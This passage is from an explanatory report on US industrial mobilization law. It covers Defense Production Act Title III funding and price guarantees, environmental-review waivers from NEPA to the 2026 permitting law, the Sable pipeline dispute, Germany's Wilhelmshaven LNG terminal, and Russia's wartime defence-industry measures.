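|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$54 million | −$100 million | −$23 million |
| Grant of $25 million | +$79 million | −$75 million | +$2 million |
| Guaranteed price of $47,000 | +$54 million | +$4 million | +$29 million |

Without support, the owner won't build. The grant makes the plant just worthwhile on average, but a bank would still see an even chance that the owner could not repay a loan. The guarantee makes the plant worthwhile at either price. It costs the government nothing if the market price is high. If the price is low, the government buys metal at $47,000 and can resell it for only $30,000, losing $17 million a year, or $170 million over the ten years.

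The guarantee lets the owner start building without waiting to see whether prices will hold, though it doesn't make construction itself any faster. The tax law of October 1940 removed a similar delay by ending the aircraft makers' refusal to sign contracts.

### From a presidential finding to a plant

Before using section 303, the president must determine that the product is essential to national defence, that industry can't reasonably be expected to supply it in time without help, and that Title III is the most practical and cost-effective way to get it. The president can't delegate this finding, as the Congressional Research Service points out, but department heads can make the equivalent findings for loans and guarantees.

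The administration must also tell the responsible committees of Congress in writing which shortfall it wants to address. If section 303 aid for one shortfall passes $50 million in total, Congress has to pass a law approving it. Loans and guarantees above $50 million require only written notice.

A president can waive most of these requirements during a national emergency, or by finding that a shortfall would severely impair national defence. The $50 million limit therefore slows a president down only if he or she chooses not to waive it. Joe Biden waived the requirements in February 2023, as did Donald Trump in each of the energy determinations he issued in April 2026.

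Waivers don't provide money, which Congress must appropriate. A department then invites proposals, chooses recipients and negotiates terms, and a firm can't count on the aid until these steps are complete. Departments sometimes announce aid earlier. The Department of Energy, in *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), promised up to $150 million for refineries while it was still selecting the recipients.

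These steps can take a long time even with waivers, as the energy money shows. Congress appropriated $1 billion on 4 July 2025. Budget records reproduced in OpenOMB's *Defense Production Act Purchases* show that none of it had been committed by the start of October. A March 2026 executive order gave Energy Secretary Chris Wright authority to award it quickly, and Trump signed the determinations on 20 April, 290 days after the appropriation.

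### Five projects, from authority to output

Times in the table run from the presidential determination where there was one. For the aluminium smelter they run from the date the Act became law, for the swab factory from the declaration of a national emergency, and for the antimony mine from the award.

| Project | Clock starts | Award | First output | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser aluminium smelter, Louisiana | September 1950 | – | December 1951 | 15 |
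| Puritan swab factory, Maine | March 2020 | April 2020 | summer 2020 | about 4 |
| MP Materials rare-earth separation, California | July 2019 | November 2020 | third quarter of 2023 | about 50 |
| Perpetua antimony mine, Idaho | December 2022 | December 2022 | 2028 or later (planned) | at least 60 |
| Appalachian Power transmission lines, Virginia | April 2026 | October 2026 | about October 2028 (planned) | about 30 |

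Kaiser broke ground at Chalmette, near New Orleans, early in 1951 and made its first metal there that December. It already ran smelters that the government had built during the war, so it knew how to build and staff another. The government had agreed to buy any aluminium that Kaiser and its main rivals couldn't sell from their new smelters in the first five years. When demand fell in the late 1950s, the producers invoked the guarantee, and the government had to add unwanted metal to its stockpile. The guarantee probably helped Kaiser commit early, but demand was strong in 1951 and the company also had the fast tax write-off, so the guarantee's effect is hard to isolate.

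Puritan, one of the few large makers of medical swabs, received $75.5 million on 29 April 2020, 47 days after the emergency declaration. It fitted out an empty building with more of the machines it already used. Few weapons plants could match that timetable, because missile parts need far more testing than swabs.

MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine, received its award sixteen months after the determination on rare-earth separation. The company then took almost three years to reach first output, about as long as the wartime bomber plants at Tulsa and Fort Worth took from contract to full operation. The award was only $9.6 million, a small part of what the company spent, so it probably did not determine how quickly the company reached output.

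Perpetua's first award, of $24.8 million, paid largely for the studies it needed to obtain permits. The company still had to wait for the permit decisions, and construction began in October 2025, almost three years after the award.

The time needed for paperwork varies widely. An award for essential medicines came ten months after Biden's determination of December 2023, and the first big transmission award came about six months after Trump's. In 2020, when hospitals were short of supplies, officials took only weeks. Except in such an emergency, faster paperwork would save months on projects that take years.

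### A small programme with a very large request

Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. The American Rescue Plan of 2021 provided $10 billion of this for the pandemic. The CARES Act of 2020 and the budget law of July 2025 added $1 billion each, a Ukraine aid law of 2022 added $600 million, and the Inflation Reduction Act added $500 million. These five laws account for the full $13.1 billion, so the total including annual defence appropriations must be somewhat higher.

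Title III funding is usually modest. The statute authorizes $133 million a year, and HigherGov's *Defense Production Act Purchases* lists a request of $265.9 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion, more than 100 times the 2026 request. This included $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missile and munitions production.

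A programme of that size would conflict with the cap on the Defense Production Act Fund. At the end of a fiscal year, the Fund may hold no more than $750 million in uncommitted money, not counting what Congress appropriated that year, and any excess returns to the Treasury. Unless Congress made an exception, officials would have about two years to commit nearly all of the $30.4 billion. The rule stops departments from hoarding money, but it could also lead them to sign weak contracts to meet the deadline.

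### What Congress did with the request

By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted it. The Pentagon had sought $1.1 trillion of its $1.45 trillion budget through annual appropriations and the other $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the reconciliation request included $113 billion for the defence industrial base. Much of the Title III money seems to have depended on that request. National Law Review's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, for example, names the Act as one source of the $48.8 billion sought for critical minerals.

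Senior Republicans disliked the split. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee argued that one-time money weakens the steady signals that persuade firms to invest in capacity. It added that almost a year after the 2025 budget law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of its money from the law. House appropriators called the approach "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

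The Senate committee moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into its regular defence bill. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* lists $40.6 billion of that for multiyear contracts for nine munitions and $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence programme. Several years of guaranteed orders can encourage a missile maker to add capacity without Title III. Such contracts give less help to chemical or minerals suppliers several steps down the supply chain, which may never receive a Pentagon contract.

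The rest of the request had little chance by then. Defense Daily's *Senate Defense Appropriators See ‘Risk’ With Army’s Reconciliation Plan* reported that Republican Senator Mitch McConnell judged there would be no further reconciliation bill. In the November elections, Democrats won both chambers of the Congress that meets in January 2027. Their leading defence appropriator, Chris Coons, said afterwards that Congress was "out of time" for another reconciliation bill, as reported alongside Defense Daily's *White House Seeks Exemptions In Next CR For Munitions Boosts, Trump Battleship*.

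Agencies meanwhile ran on a stopgap law, described in Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026). The White House asked for another that would last until 31 March, with exceptions that included higher munitions production, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). CBS News, in *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, considered a further stopgap inevitable. For a firm deciding whether to build a plant, a price guarantee is worth only as much as the government's ability to pay it, and that ability was uncertain for most of 2026.

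### Gas, coal, power lines and refineries

The $1 billion from the 2025 law was already available, and it went to energy. The statute did not require this, but Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the White House and Republican lawmakers intended it for fossil-fuel projects. The money expires on 30 September 2027.

| Use announced in 2026 | Amount |
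|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | up to $425 million |
| Oil refineries, recipients not yet chosen | up to $150 million |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | up to $75 million |
| Transmission lines in Virginia and West Virginia | up to $50 million |
| Constitution gas pipeline, Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |

These come to as much as $742 million. On 22 October Trump also signed a memorandum giving the Secretary of War the same petroleum finding that the Energy Department had held since April. National Law Review's *President Finds Petroleum Capacity Essential to National Defense Under the DPA* notes that the memorandum names no projects or sums.

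The administration bases its case on security of supply, arguing that the armed forces need fuel, bases and factories need electricity, and allies buy American gas. Wright also argued that refinery closures had left the country short of refining capacity. The Department of Energy expects its aid to raise output by millions of gallons a day.

Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow objects in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that presidents of both parties have used an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidize favoured industries. Republicans had made a similar complaint when Biden used Title III for clean energy. Legally, the objection is weaker than it sounds, because Congress did much of the expanding itself by including energy production and critical infrastructure in the Act's definition of national defence.

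A better objection is that some of these projects may not have needed the money, or needed something else more. New York officials have opposed the Constitution pipeline for years, and $42 million doesn't remove their opposition. A regulated utility can normally recover the cost of new lines from its customers, so the aid to Appalachian Power may lower bills more than it speeds up construction. *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that the department turned to the Act as an older infrastructure grant ran out, which suggests that Title III was partly replacing an ordinary subsidy. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that experts were sceptical that the refinery money would do much to lower fuel prices.

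Critics also suspect political favouritism. Roll Call found that in October, weeks before the elections, officials announced several projects alongside Republicans in contested races. Representative Mike Lawler attended the pipeline announcement in New York, and Vice President JD Vance promised aid for a refinery in Tyler, Texas, while campaigning for the Republican Senate candidate. These appearances are weak evidence of why officials picked the projects, although the timing looks political. The department's scores for successful and rejected applicants would be better evidence.

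### Government as shareholder

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which put it on course to become the company's largest shareholder. It also guaranteed the company at least $110 a kilogram for ten years for neodymium-praseodymium, the rare-earth product used in strong magnets. The price floor works like the one in the refinery example and addresses the same fear, in this case that Chinese producers will push prices below the cost of American output.

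The stock gives taxpayers a share of the profit if the guarantee makes the company valuable. It also gives the government a reason to favour one firm over competitors that might sell the metal for less. MP Materials' filings cite section 303 as the authority for the investment, but that section doesn't mention equity. The government's lawyers presumably rely on the section's broad permission to "make provision" for incentives. Some members of Congress cautiously supported the deal, while others asked for its legal basis.

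### What H.R. 7688 would change

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would let the government take equity stakes of less than 15 per cent in companies. The MP Materials deal could raise the government's stake in that company to about 15 per cent, so a similar deal might have to be smaller. Officials would have to report that the firm couldn't raise the equity privately on reasonable terms, and they would have to sell the shares as soon as commercially feasible.

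The bill's other main changes to Title III concern who approves aid and how much money the Fund can hold.

| Rule | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the section 303 finding | The president | A member of the interagency Defense Production Act Committee |
| Threshold for notice to Congress | $50 million | $100 million |
| Section 303 aid above the threshold | Act of Congress, unless waived | Written notice |
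| Waiver of these requirements | In an emergency or severe shortfall | None |
| Uncommitted money at year-end | $750 million | $2 billion |
| Annual authorization | $133 million | $250 million |
| Length of a subsidy | No limit | One year, with renewals of up to 180 days |
| Manager of the Fund | Secretary of Defense | Secretary of the Treasury |

Large awards would no longer need an act of Congress, but the president would always have to notify a committee before spending the money. This would probably take little time, and it would give members a chance to object. The higher cap would make it easier to save for a large plant. The limit on subsidies would make it harder to support one, because a firm that needs several years to build and test a plant couldn't rely on aid it had to renew every few months. Purchase commitments would suit such a firm better.

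The bill would also bar Title III aid to companies in which the president, the vice president, committee members or their close relatives hold 20 per cent or more. A separate initiative would let officials offer price floors and purchase commitments to mineral producers in NATO countries and other major allies. Current law limits aid to firms in the United States and Canada and, in some circumstances, Britain and Australia.

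The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 on 15 April 2026. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

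## Waiving environmental review and permits, 1970–2026

A firm that receives Title III money still needs permits to build, and Perpetua's antimony mine in Idaho had to wait for them after its first award. Many such delays stem from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a federal law that took effect on 1 January 1970. To save time, American governments have since changed how environmental reviews work, exempted particular projects from them, or suspended the law altogether. In 2026 the Trump administration also tried using the Defense Production Act to override a state's permits.

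### What NEPA requires

NEPA requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. Approving a private plant can count as a federal action if the plant needs a federal permit, federal land or federal money. Types of action that rarely cause significant harm qualify for a categorical exclusion and need little study. For other actions, the agency writes an environmental assessment if the effects are uncertain, or a full environmental impact statement if they are likely to be significant.

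An impact statement covers the expected harm, the alternatives and any resources the project would permanently use up. According to House Natural Resources Committee staff (2025), the agency usually announces the study, asks the public what it should cover, publishes a draft for at least 45 days of comment, publishes a final version, waits 30 days and then issues its decision. The comment and waiting periods alone take at least 75 days.

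Completing a NEPA review doesn't authorize a project. The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* explains that NEPA is a procedural law and that separate laws generally govern permits. If a government waives only NEPA, the builder may still need a water permit.

The White House Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees NEPA, found that environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of 4.5 years and a median of 3.5. In 2023 Congress set deadlines of two years for impact statements and one year for environmental assessments. Lawsuits can add to the wait. Staff of the House Natural Resources Committee (2024), who wanted to change the law, reported that lawsuits over impact statements lasted 4.2 years on average. But opponents challenge only a minority of impact statements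 in court, and a project can usually proceed during a lawsuit unless a court stops it.

These averages do not show how much time a waiver would save. Developers often design a project, raise money and buy land during the review, so skipping it may not let construction start any sooner.

### Emergency arrangements and the Navy's sonar

From 1978, the rules of the Council on Environmental Quality let an agency in an emergency agree on "alternative arrangements" with the Council instead of following the normal environmental review procedure. The arrangements could cover only what was needed to control the emergency's immediate effects, and the agency still had to study the environmental harm in some form. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–1991, the Air Force flew transport aircraft at night from Westover, a base in Massachusetts, under such an arrangement, which a federal court upheld.

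The best-known dispute concerned Navy training off southern California. The Navy planned 14 exercises with a type of sonar that can harm whales, and it prepared an environmental assessment instead of an impact statement. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued. In January 2008 a district judge let the exercises continue under restrictions. The Navy objected to two of them, which required it to switch off the sonar when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards and to reduce the sonar's power in certain sea conditions. Within two weeks the Council on Environmental Quality had approved alternative arrangements. The lower courts kept the restrictions anyway, partly because they saw no emergency in exercises the Navy had planned long in advance.

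In *Winter v. NRDC*, decided on 12 November 2008, the Supreme Court lifted the two restrictions. It held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. The judge must also weigh the harm to each side and the public interest, and the Court thought the Navy's need for realistic training clearly outweighed the harm to wildlife. It did not decide whether the emergency arrangements were lawful. The case therefore gives the military a strong argument against an injunction but does not excuse it from NEPA.

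The Council rescinded its regulations with effect from 11 April 2025, after President Trump ordered a change that January. Each agency now follows its own procedures. The Interior Department's emergency rule lets an official act before finishing a review if the action is urgently needed to protect life, property or important natural or cultural resources. The official must still consult the Council about further actions with significant effects. Agencies have thus kept much of the old method, but emergency practice may differ more between them without a single binding rule.

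### Exempting one project by statute

Congress can exempt a project from further environmental review, as it did for the oil pipeline across Alaska. Environmental groups had blocked the pipeline in court in 1970 under the new National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). On 16 November 1973, during the Arab oil embargo, the president signed an act declaring that the project needed no further NEPA review and sharply limiting lawsuits. The act ended a legal dispute of more than three years, but construction took most of the next 43 months. Crews began work on a supply road in April 1974, and oil first entered the pipeline in June 1977.

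Exempting a project from further review brings results sooner when most of the construction is finished. The Mountain Valley gas pipeline in Virginia and West Virginia was mostly built when Congress approved its remaining permits and barred most court review in June 2023, and it entered service a year later.

### Waiving every law in the way of the border wall

The broadest American power to waive laws for construction applies to barriers on the Mexican border. A 1996 immigration law let the attorney general waive NEPA and the Endangered Species Act to build barriers quickly. In 2004, California's coastal regulator objected to the last 3.5 miles of a fence near San Diego under a different law, which the waiver did not cover.

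Congress responded in the REAL ID Act of May 2005. The act lets the secretary of homeland security waive "all legal requirements" to ensure quick construction, and gives the secretary sole discretion to decide which waivers are necessary. A waiver takes effect when the department publishes it in the Federal Register. Opponents can sue only in a federal district court, on constitutional grounds and within 60 days. They can appeal the ruling only by asking the Supreme Court to take the case.

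Secretary Michael Chertoff used the new power in September 2005 for the San Diego fence. In April 2008 he waived more than 30 laws along about 470 miles of border. The laws included the Clean Water Act, the Safe Drinking Water Act and laws protecting historic sites and Native American graves. Later secretaries waived similar sets of laws.

| Border segment | Waiver published | Construction | Time between |
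|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, last 3.5 miles | 22 September 2005 | Main earthwork began in 2008 | more than two years |
| San Pedro, Arizona | 26 October 2007 | Resumed soon afterwards | days or weeks |
| San Diego, 14 miles of replacement wall | 2 August 2017 | Began 1 June 2018 | 303 days |
| Calexico, California, about 2 miles | 12 September 2017 | Began 21 February 2018 | 162 days |
| Santa Teresa, New Mexico, 20 miles | 22 January 2018 | Began 9 April 2018 | 77 days |

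San Pedro is the clearest evidence that a waiver saved time. Crews were already building when a judge stopped them on 10 October 2007 because of a likely NEPA violation. Chertoff issued the waiver 16 days later, and work resumed because the builders already had everything else they needed.

At the other sites, the government still had to finish designs and hire contractors. It hired the Calexico builder in November 2017, two months after the waiver, and work started on 21 February 2018. California and several environmental groups had sued over the waivers for Calexico and San Diego, but no injunction delayed construction, and a federal judge ruled for the government on 27 February.

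Land ownership explains much of the difference between Texas and the states to its west. The federal government has owned a 60-foot-wide strip along much of the border in California, Arizona and New Mexico since 1907, while most border land in Texas is private. The secretary can waive statutes but not the Constitution's requirement to pay for property. The government could use the same declaration-of-taking procedure as at Oak Ridge, but its staff first had to survey each tract and find every owner, including heirs who had never registered their shares. GAO reported in November 2020 that the government had acquired 135 private tracts since 2017 and was still trying to acquire 991 more.

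Funding caused further delays. Disagreement over money for the wall closed part of the government for 35 days from December 2018. President Trump then declared a national emergency and redirected military funds. Lawsuits held up some of that money until the Supreme Court let the administration spend it in July 2019. The waivers did not prevent President Biden from stopping construction on his first day in office in 2021.

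Construction has since restarted with $46.5 billion from the budget law of July 2025, and opponents are still suing. Vladeck reports in *263. Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA* that in November 2026 the Supreme Court let work continue along a stretch of the Texas border that includes Big Bend National Park.

### Reviews in 14 and 28 days

On 20 January 2025 President Trump declared a national energy emergency and told agencies to use any lawful emergency powers to expand energy supply. His definition of energy left out wind and solar power. In April the Interior Department announced it would complete environmental assessments for eligible projects in about 14 days and impact statements in about 28. The usual comment and waiting periods for impact statements take 75 days, so officials could not meet the 28-day target simply by working faster.

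The Velvet-Wood uranium and vanadium mine in Utah was the first project. The department announced the review on 12 May 2025 and approved the mine on 23 May. The company broke ground 167 days later, on 6 November. The approval was unusually easy because the plan reused an old underground mine and would disturb only about three acres of new ground. The company also needed state approvals and a working mill, and the mill it owned had been idle since 1982. Even if the 11-day review saved months of permitting time, it may not have brought uranium production forward by as much.

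Washington and 14 other states sued on 9 May 2025, arguing that there was no energy emergency and that agencies were using emergency procedures to avoid ordinary environmental law. The threat of such a lawsuit can offset some of the time a developer saves. A court that finds a two-week study inadequate may send it back to the agency, and lenders may hesitate to finance a plant whose permit could be overturned.

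Trump issued a separate order for data centres on 23 July 2025. It covered artificial intelligence facilities that needed more than 100 megawatts of new power, projects with at least $500 million of investment, and related power lines and equipment. The order directed agencies to look for categorical exclusions, offer suitable federal land, and presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA. It did not waive any statute, and it probably has little effect on construction times for the many data centres on private land that need few federal permits. Developers of those sites often wait longer for a grid connection than for federal permits.

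### Can a priority order override a state permit?

In March 2026 the Energy Department used the Defense Production Act to restart an oil pipeline near Santa Barbara that California had kept closed. The pipeline had burst in 2015, and a court-approved 2020 settlement required the consent of California's State Fire Marshal before it could reopen. Sable Offshore, a Texas company, bought the pipeline and the connected offshore oilfield in 2024.

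The Fire Marshal refused consent in October 2025, concluding that Sable had not finished the required repairs. According to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Trump White House Trumps State of California in Fight over Sable Offshore* (2026), the state wanted repairs wherever corrosion had reached 30 per cent, while Sable said it had repaired everything at 40 per cent or more. Sable also lacked permission to cross a state park, and a state court had forbidden a restart without the necessary approvals. In December a federal pipeline regulator took over jurisdiction and approved the restart, but the state obstacles remained.

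| Event | Date | Days from the order |
|---|---|---|
| Sable asks for an order under the Act | 12 December 2025 | −91 |
| Justice Department issues a supporting opinion | 3 March 2026 | −10 |
| Energy Department issues the order | 13 March | 0 |
| Sable restarts the pipeline | 14 March | 1 |
| State judge keeps her injunction in place | 17 March | 4 |
| California sues the Energy Department | 23 March | 10 |
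| State judge rules that the order does not excuse breaking state law | 17 April | 35 |
| Federal judge Dolly Gee dismisses a related suit by Sable | 14 July | 123 |
| Federal judge Stephen Wilson upholds the order | 19 August | 159 |

*Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the government's case. Under the Constitution, federal law prevails when a company cannot obey both it and a state law. A presidential order has the force of federal law if Congress authorized it. The office concluded that the Defense Production Act authorized this order, which would place it in the category where Justice Jackson thought presidential power was greatest. The office accepted, without verifying it, Sable's account of how California had blocked the pipeline.

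Opponents argue that Title I only lets the government change which customers a company serves first. Environmental groups said in a press release that the order identified no existing contract for Sable to prioritize (Santa Barbara Independent, *Environmental Groups Oppose Trump Administration Order Facilitating Restart of Failed Oil Pipeline*, 2026). State court Judge Donna Geck ruled more broadly that nothing lets a company under such an order "violate other laws" (Los Angeles Times, *California judge rebukes Trump-backed plan that bypasses state authority*, 2026).

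Goldberg (2026), in *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States*, explains that federal judge Gee dismissed Sable's suit over county permits because the company had shown no contracts that would have to give way to prioritized ones. Gee did not decide whether the Defense Production Act can override state law. Wilson, another federal judge, decided that it can, reasoning that a power to compel production implies a power to displace state laws that prevent it. A former Justice Department lawyer told Goldberg that no court had ever read the Act so broadly.

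Even Wilson did not treat the order as a waiver of safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge allows controversial oil company to continue pumping, strips California of oversight* (2026) reports that the settlement's safety conditions still apply, but a federal regulator now enforces them. Wilson also fined Sable almost $1.5 million for violating the settlement. A border wall waiver, by contrast, removes the legal requirement.

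California appealed immediately, and 20 other states have filed briefs in support. In November, California and environmental groups also asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to block the federal approval of Sable's restart plan (Konnath, 2026, *Feds Swiped State Power For Calif. Pipeline, 9th Circ. Told*). The narrower reading of the Act seems stronger because Title I refers to contracts, materials and facilities but not to permits, and Congress was much more explicit when it wanted to let an official waive laws at the border. The government can reply that a priority order is useless if a state can forbid the company to fill it.

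The order took effect long before any appeals court could rule on it. Oil flowed for more than five months before Wilson's decision, and by October Sable reported moving about 50,000 barrels a day, according to KCLU's *New legal challenges filed against Sable Offshore* (2026). The restart took one day because the wells, platforms and pipeline already existed, and the company had been trying to reopen them for months. A new munitions plant could not start nearly that quickly, because it would have to be built first. It is also unclear how much of the time was saved by skipping paperwork. If the Fire Marshal was right about the corrosion, some of it was saved by skipping repairs.

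A law professor told Goldberg that even if the government wins the appeal, states could still sue over violations of federal law and refuse permits they issue under federal statutes such as the Clean Water Act.

### The permitting law of December 2026

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026. KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026) reports that the Senate passed it 62 to 33 in November and the House passed it 249 to 176 on 1 December. Agencies can use the new law without declaring an emergency.

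The table combines information from Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill*, The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) and the Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Reviews and the 118th Congress*. The row on injunctions comes from National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Reform Would Reshape NEPA Review* (2026), which describes the bill as introduced, before the Senate amended it.

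| Rule | Before | New law |
|---|---|---|
| Time to challenge an approval | Usually six years | 150 days for many claims |
| Impact statement deadline | Two years | Two years, with consequences for late agencies |
| Decision after the review | No general deadline | 120 days in most cases |
| Preliminary injunction based only on NEPA | Possible | Unavailable |
| Revoking a permit in effect | Depended on the law behind the permit | Limited to cases such as fraud, illegality or immediate danger |

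The changes to the rules for lawsuits may save more time than the review deadlines, because developers will learn much sooner whether anyone will sue. Courts will also have less power to stop work. On 26 October, a judge temporarily blocked the redesign of a public golf course in Washington, D.C., after finding that officials had probably split the project into parts to avoid a NEPA review. Lowenstein Sandler's *NEPA Deference Under Seven County Has Its Limits* (2026) notes that she did so even though the Supreme Court had told courts in 2025 to defer heavily to agencies under NEPA. The bill as introduced would bar courts from issuing such an order for a NEPA violation alone.

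According to National Law Review's *Senate Negotiators Reach Agreement on Permitting Reform Text* (2026), the original bill exempted repairs to existing pipelines from environmental review. It also exempted most federal loans and grants to private parties, unless the government substantially controlled how they spent the money. The Senate restored reviews for two transport loan programmes. If the general exemption for loans and grants survived, a Title III grant might no longer trigger a review by itself.

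Many tribes and environmental groups opposed the law. Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026) explains that the law requires historic-preservation review for fewer projects and involves tribes only after agencies have set the review's scope. A tribe that misses a shortened deadline can lose the right to have earlier findings reconsidered.

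Energy Secretary Chris Wright said more than $1 trillion of funded projects were "just sitting there because permitting is holding them up", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. But some of those projects presumably also lack equipment, workers or a grid connection.

### Germany's first gas terminal

Germany built its first terminal for importing liquefied natural gas in less time than most American agencies take to complete an environmental impact statement. Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced plans for two terminals three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the first, at Wilhelmshaven on the North Sea, opened less than ten months later.

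| Step in 2022 | Date | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Scholz announces the terminals | 27 February | 0 |
| Pile driving begins at Wilhelmshaven | 5 May | 67 |
| Liquefied gas acceleration law takes effect | 1 June | 94 |
| Builders finish the jetty | 15 November | 261 |
| Terminal opens | 17 December | 293 |

The new law let officials skip the environmental impact assessment for a floating terminal if faster approval could help avert a gas shortage. It cut the time for public inspection of the plans to one week, with one more week for objections. It applied only to the terminals it named.

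Work at sea began 27 days before the law took effect, under an early permission from the state authorities, so the law alone cannot explain the speed. The government also chose a design that needed little construction. It chartered a ship that could already turn liquefied gas back into vapour, and builders extended an existing jetty to moor it. They still had to lay a 26-kilometre pipeline to the gas network. Some of the planning was already done, because the energy company Uniper had studied a terminal at Wilhelmshaven before the war and shelved it for lack of customers.

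Waiving the environmental assessment saved so much time at Wilhelmshaven because the ship was ready and construction could finish within months. A permanent terminal on land, with storage tanks, usually takes several years to build. If Germany had needed to order a new ship, the wait for it would probably have been longer than the review.

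## Russia's legal mobilization of industry since 2022

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, its leaders expected a short war and had prepared few laws for directing industry in a long one. Parliament granted the main powers in July. By 2025 Russian factories were making many times more artillery ammunition than before the war, and the new powers were one of several causes. Soviet stocks kept the army supplied while production grew.

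### The new powers

| Measure | Date in 2022 | Days after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Law on directed bank lending signed | 25 February | 1 |
| Parliament passes the law on special economic measures | 6 July | 132 |
| That law takes effect | 25 July | 151 |
| Government issues overtime rules under it | 1 August | 158 |
| Partial mobilization, with draft exemptions for defence workers | 21 September | 209 |
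| Criminal penalties for failing defence orders | 24 September | 212 |
| Coordination council created | 21 October | 239 |

The July law added an article to Russia's 1996 law on defence, *Об обороне*. During a military operation abroad, the government can now introduce "special measures" in the economy. It can reopen mothballed plants, release goods from state reserves, and set special rules on overtime, night shifts, holidays and leave at the organizations it chooses. Once it has introduced such measures, no firm, private or state-owned, may refuse a contract to supply the operation.

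Deputy Prime Minister Yury Borisov told parliament that the load on the defence industry had "increased significantly", according to BusinessLIVE's *Russia moves a step closer to a war economy* (2022). *Russia* (2022), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW, concluded that the law gave the authorities roughly the powers they would have had under general mobilization. The law was unclear about which firms it covered, and the law firm Lidings expected the government to decide this each time it introduced measures.

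In September another law made it a crime for managers to break the terms of a defence contract, punishable by up to eight years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The Defense Production Act's maximum is one year. The same week, President Vladimir Putin called up about 300,000 reservists but exempted defence workers for as long as they kept their jobs. Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu later put the number exempted at more than 830,000. The exemption gave men a strong reason to stay at their factories, but unlike Britain in the Second World War, the government did not direct civilians into jobs on a large scale.

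The coordination council came last. It sets targets for supplying the army and controls prices and logistics, and its decisions bind businesses as well as officials, according to The Moscow Times' *Amid Ukraine War, Putin is Changing How Russia is Governed* (2022). Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin chairs it. Meduza (2022) reported that Industry Minister Denis Manturov took charge of arms deliveries and that the council first met three days after Putin's decree. The council could start quickly because, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Through pandemic to war* (2022) explains, Putin had copied the body that managed the Covid-19 response.

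Russia took 239 days to set up central control of war production, longer than the United States took after Pearl Harbor but less time than it took in the First World War. Putin controlled parliament and could have had both the law and the council much sooner, so most of the delay probably came from his reluctance to admit that the war would be long.

### How an order reaches a factory

The Defence Ministry buys weapons through an annual plan called the state defence order. The ministry signs a contract with a lead contractor, often part of the state-owned conglomerate Rostec, and the contractor then signs its own with suppliers. An artillery round needs a shell, a fuse and a cartridge case filled with powder, so one order can involve several plants. Militarnyi's *Secrets of the “State Defense Order”*, a Ukrainian study of these contracts, found that one contractor, GosNIImash, received two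 orders in 2024 for 838,000 rounds of 122 mm ammunition. Such contracts last no more than two years and rely heavily on credit.

Since July 2022 the ministry has also been able to change the terms of signed contracts and buy without a tender. Unlike the American rules on rated orders, the Russian article lists no grounds on which a supplier may refuse. It also does not rank orders, so a firm with more defence contracts than it can fill must get instructions from elsewhere on which to fill first. A body like the council can settle such conflicts.

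The ban on refusing defence contracts changed little for many plants. Sergei Aleksashenko, a former deputy finance minister, told The Moscow Times that these contracts had never followed market principles, because the ministry "twisted arms, issued orders and set its prices". The ban mattered more for private firms, which, OSW notes, had avoided defence work because of bureaucracy, security rules, late payment and low profits.

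### Directed loans and seized companies

Factories have to buy steel and pay workers before they deliver, and the Russian state has made banks lend them the money. Craig Kennedy, a former investment banker, traces the practice in *Russia's Hidden War Debt*. From the end of 2010, the government guaranteed bank loans to arms makers so that it could rearm without showing the full cost in its budget. By 2016 the arms makers owed about 1.2 trillion roubles. They could not repay much of it, and the state had to pay the banks.

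Some banks grew reluctant to lend more. In December 2021, two months before the invasion, the government introduced a bill obliging banks to lend to defence firms on terms it would set, including loan size and the borrower's required creditworthiness. Putin signed it the day after the invasion began. It became law sooner after the invasion than any other wartime measure because officials had drafted it in advance.

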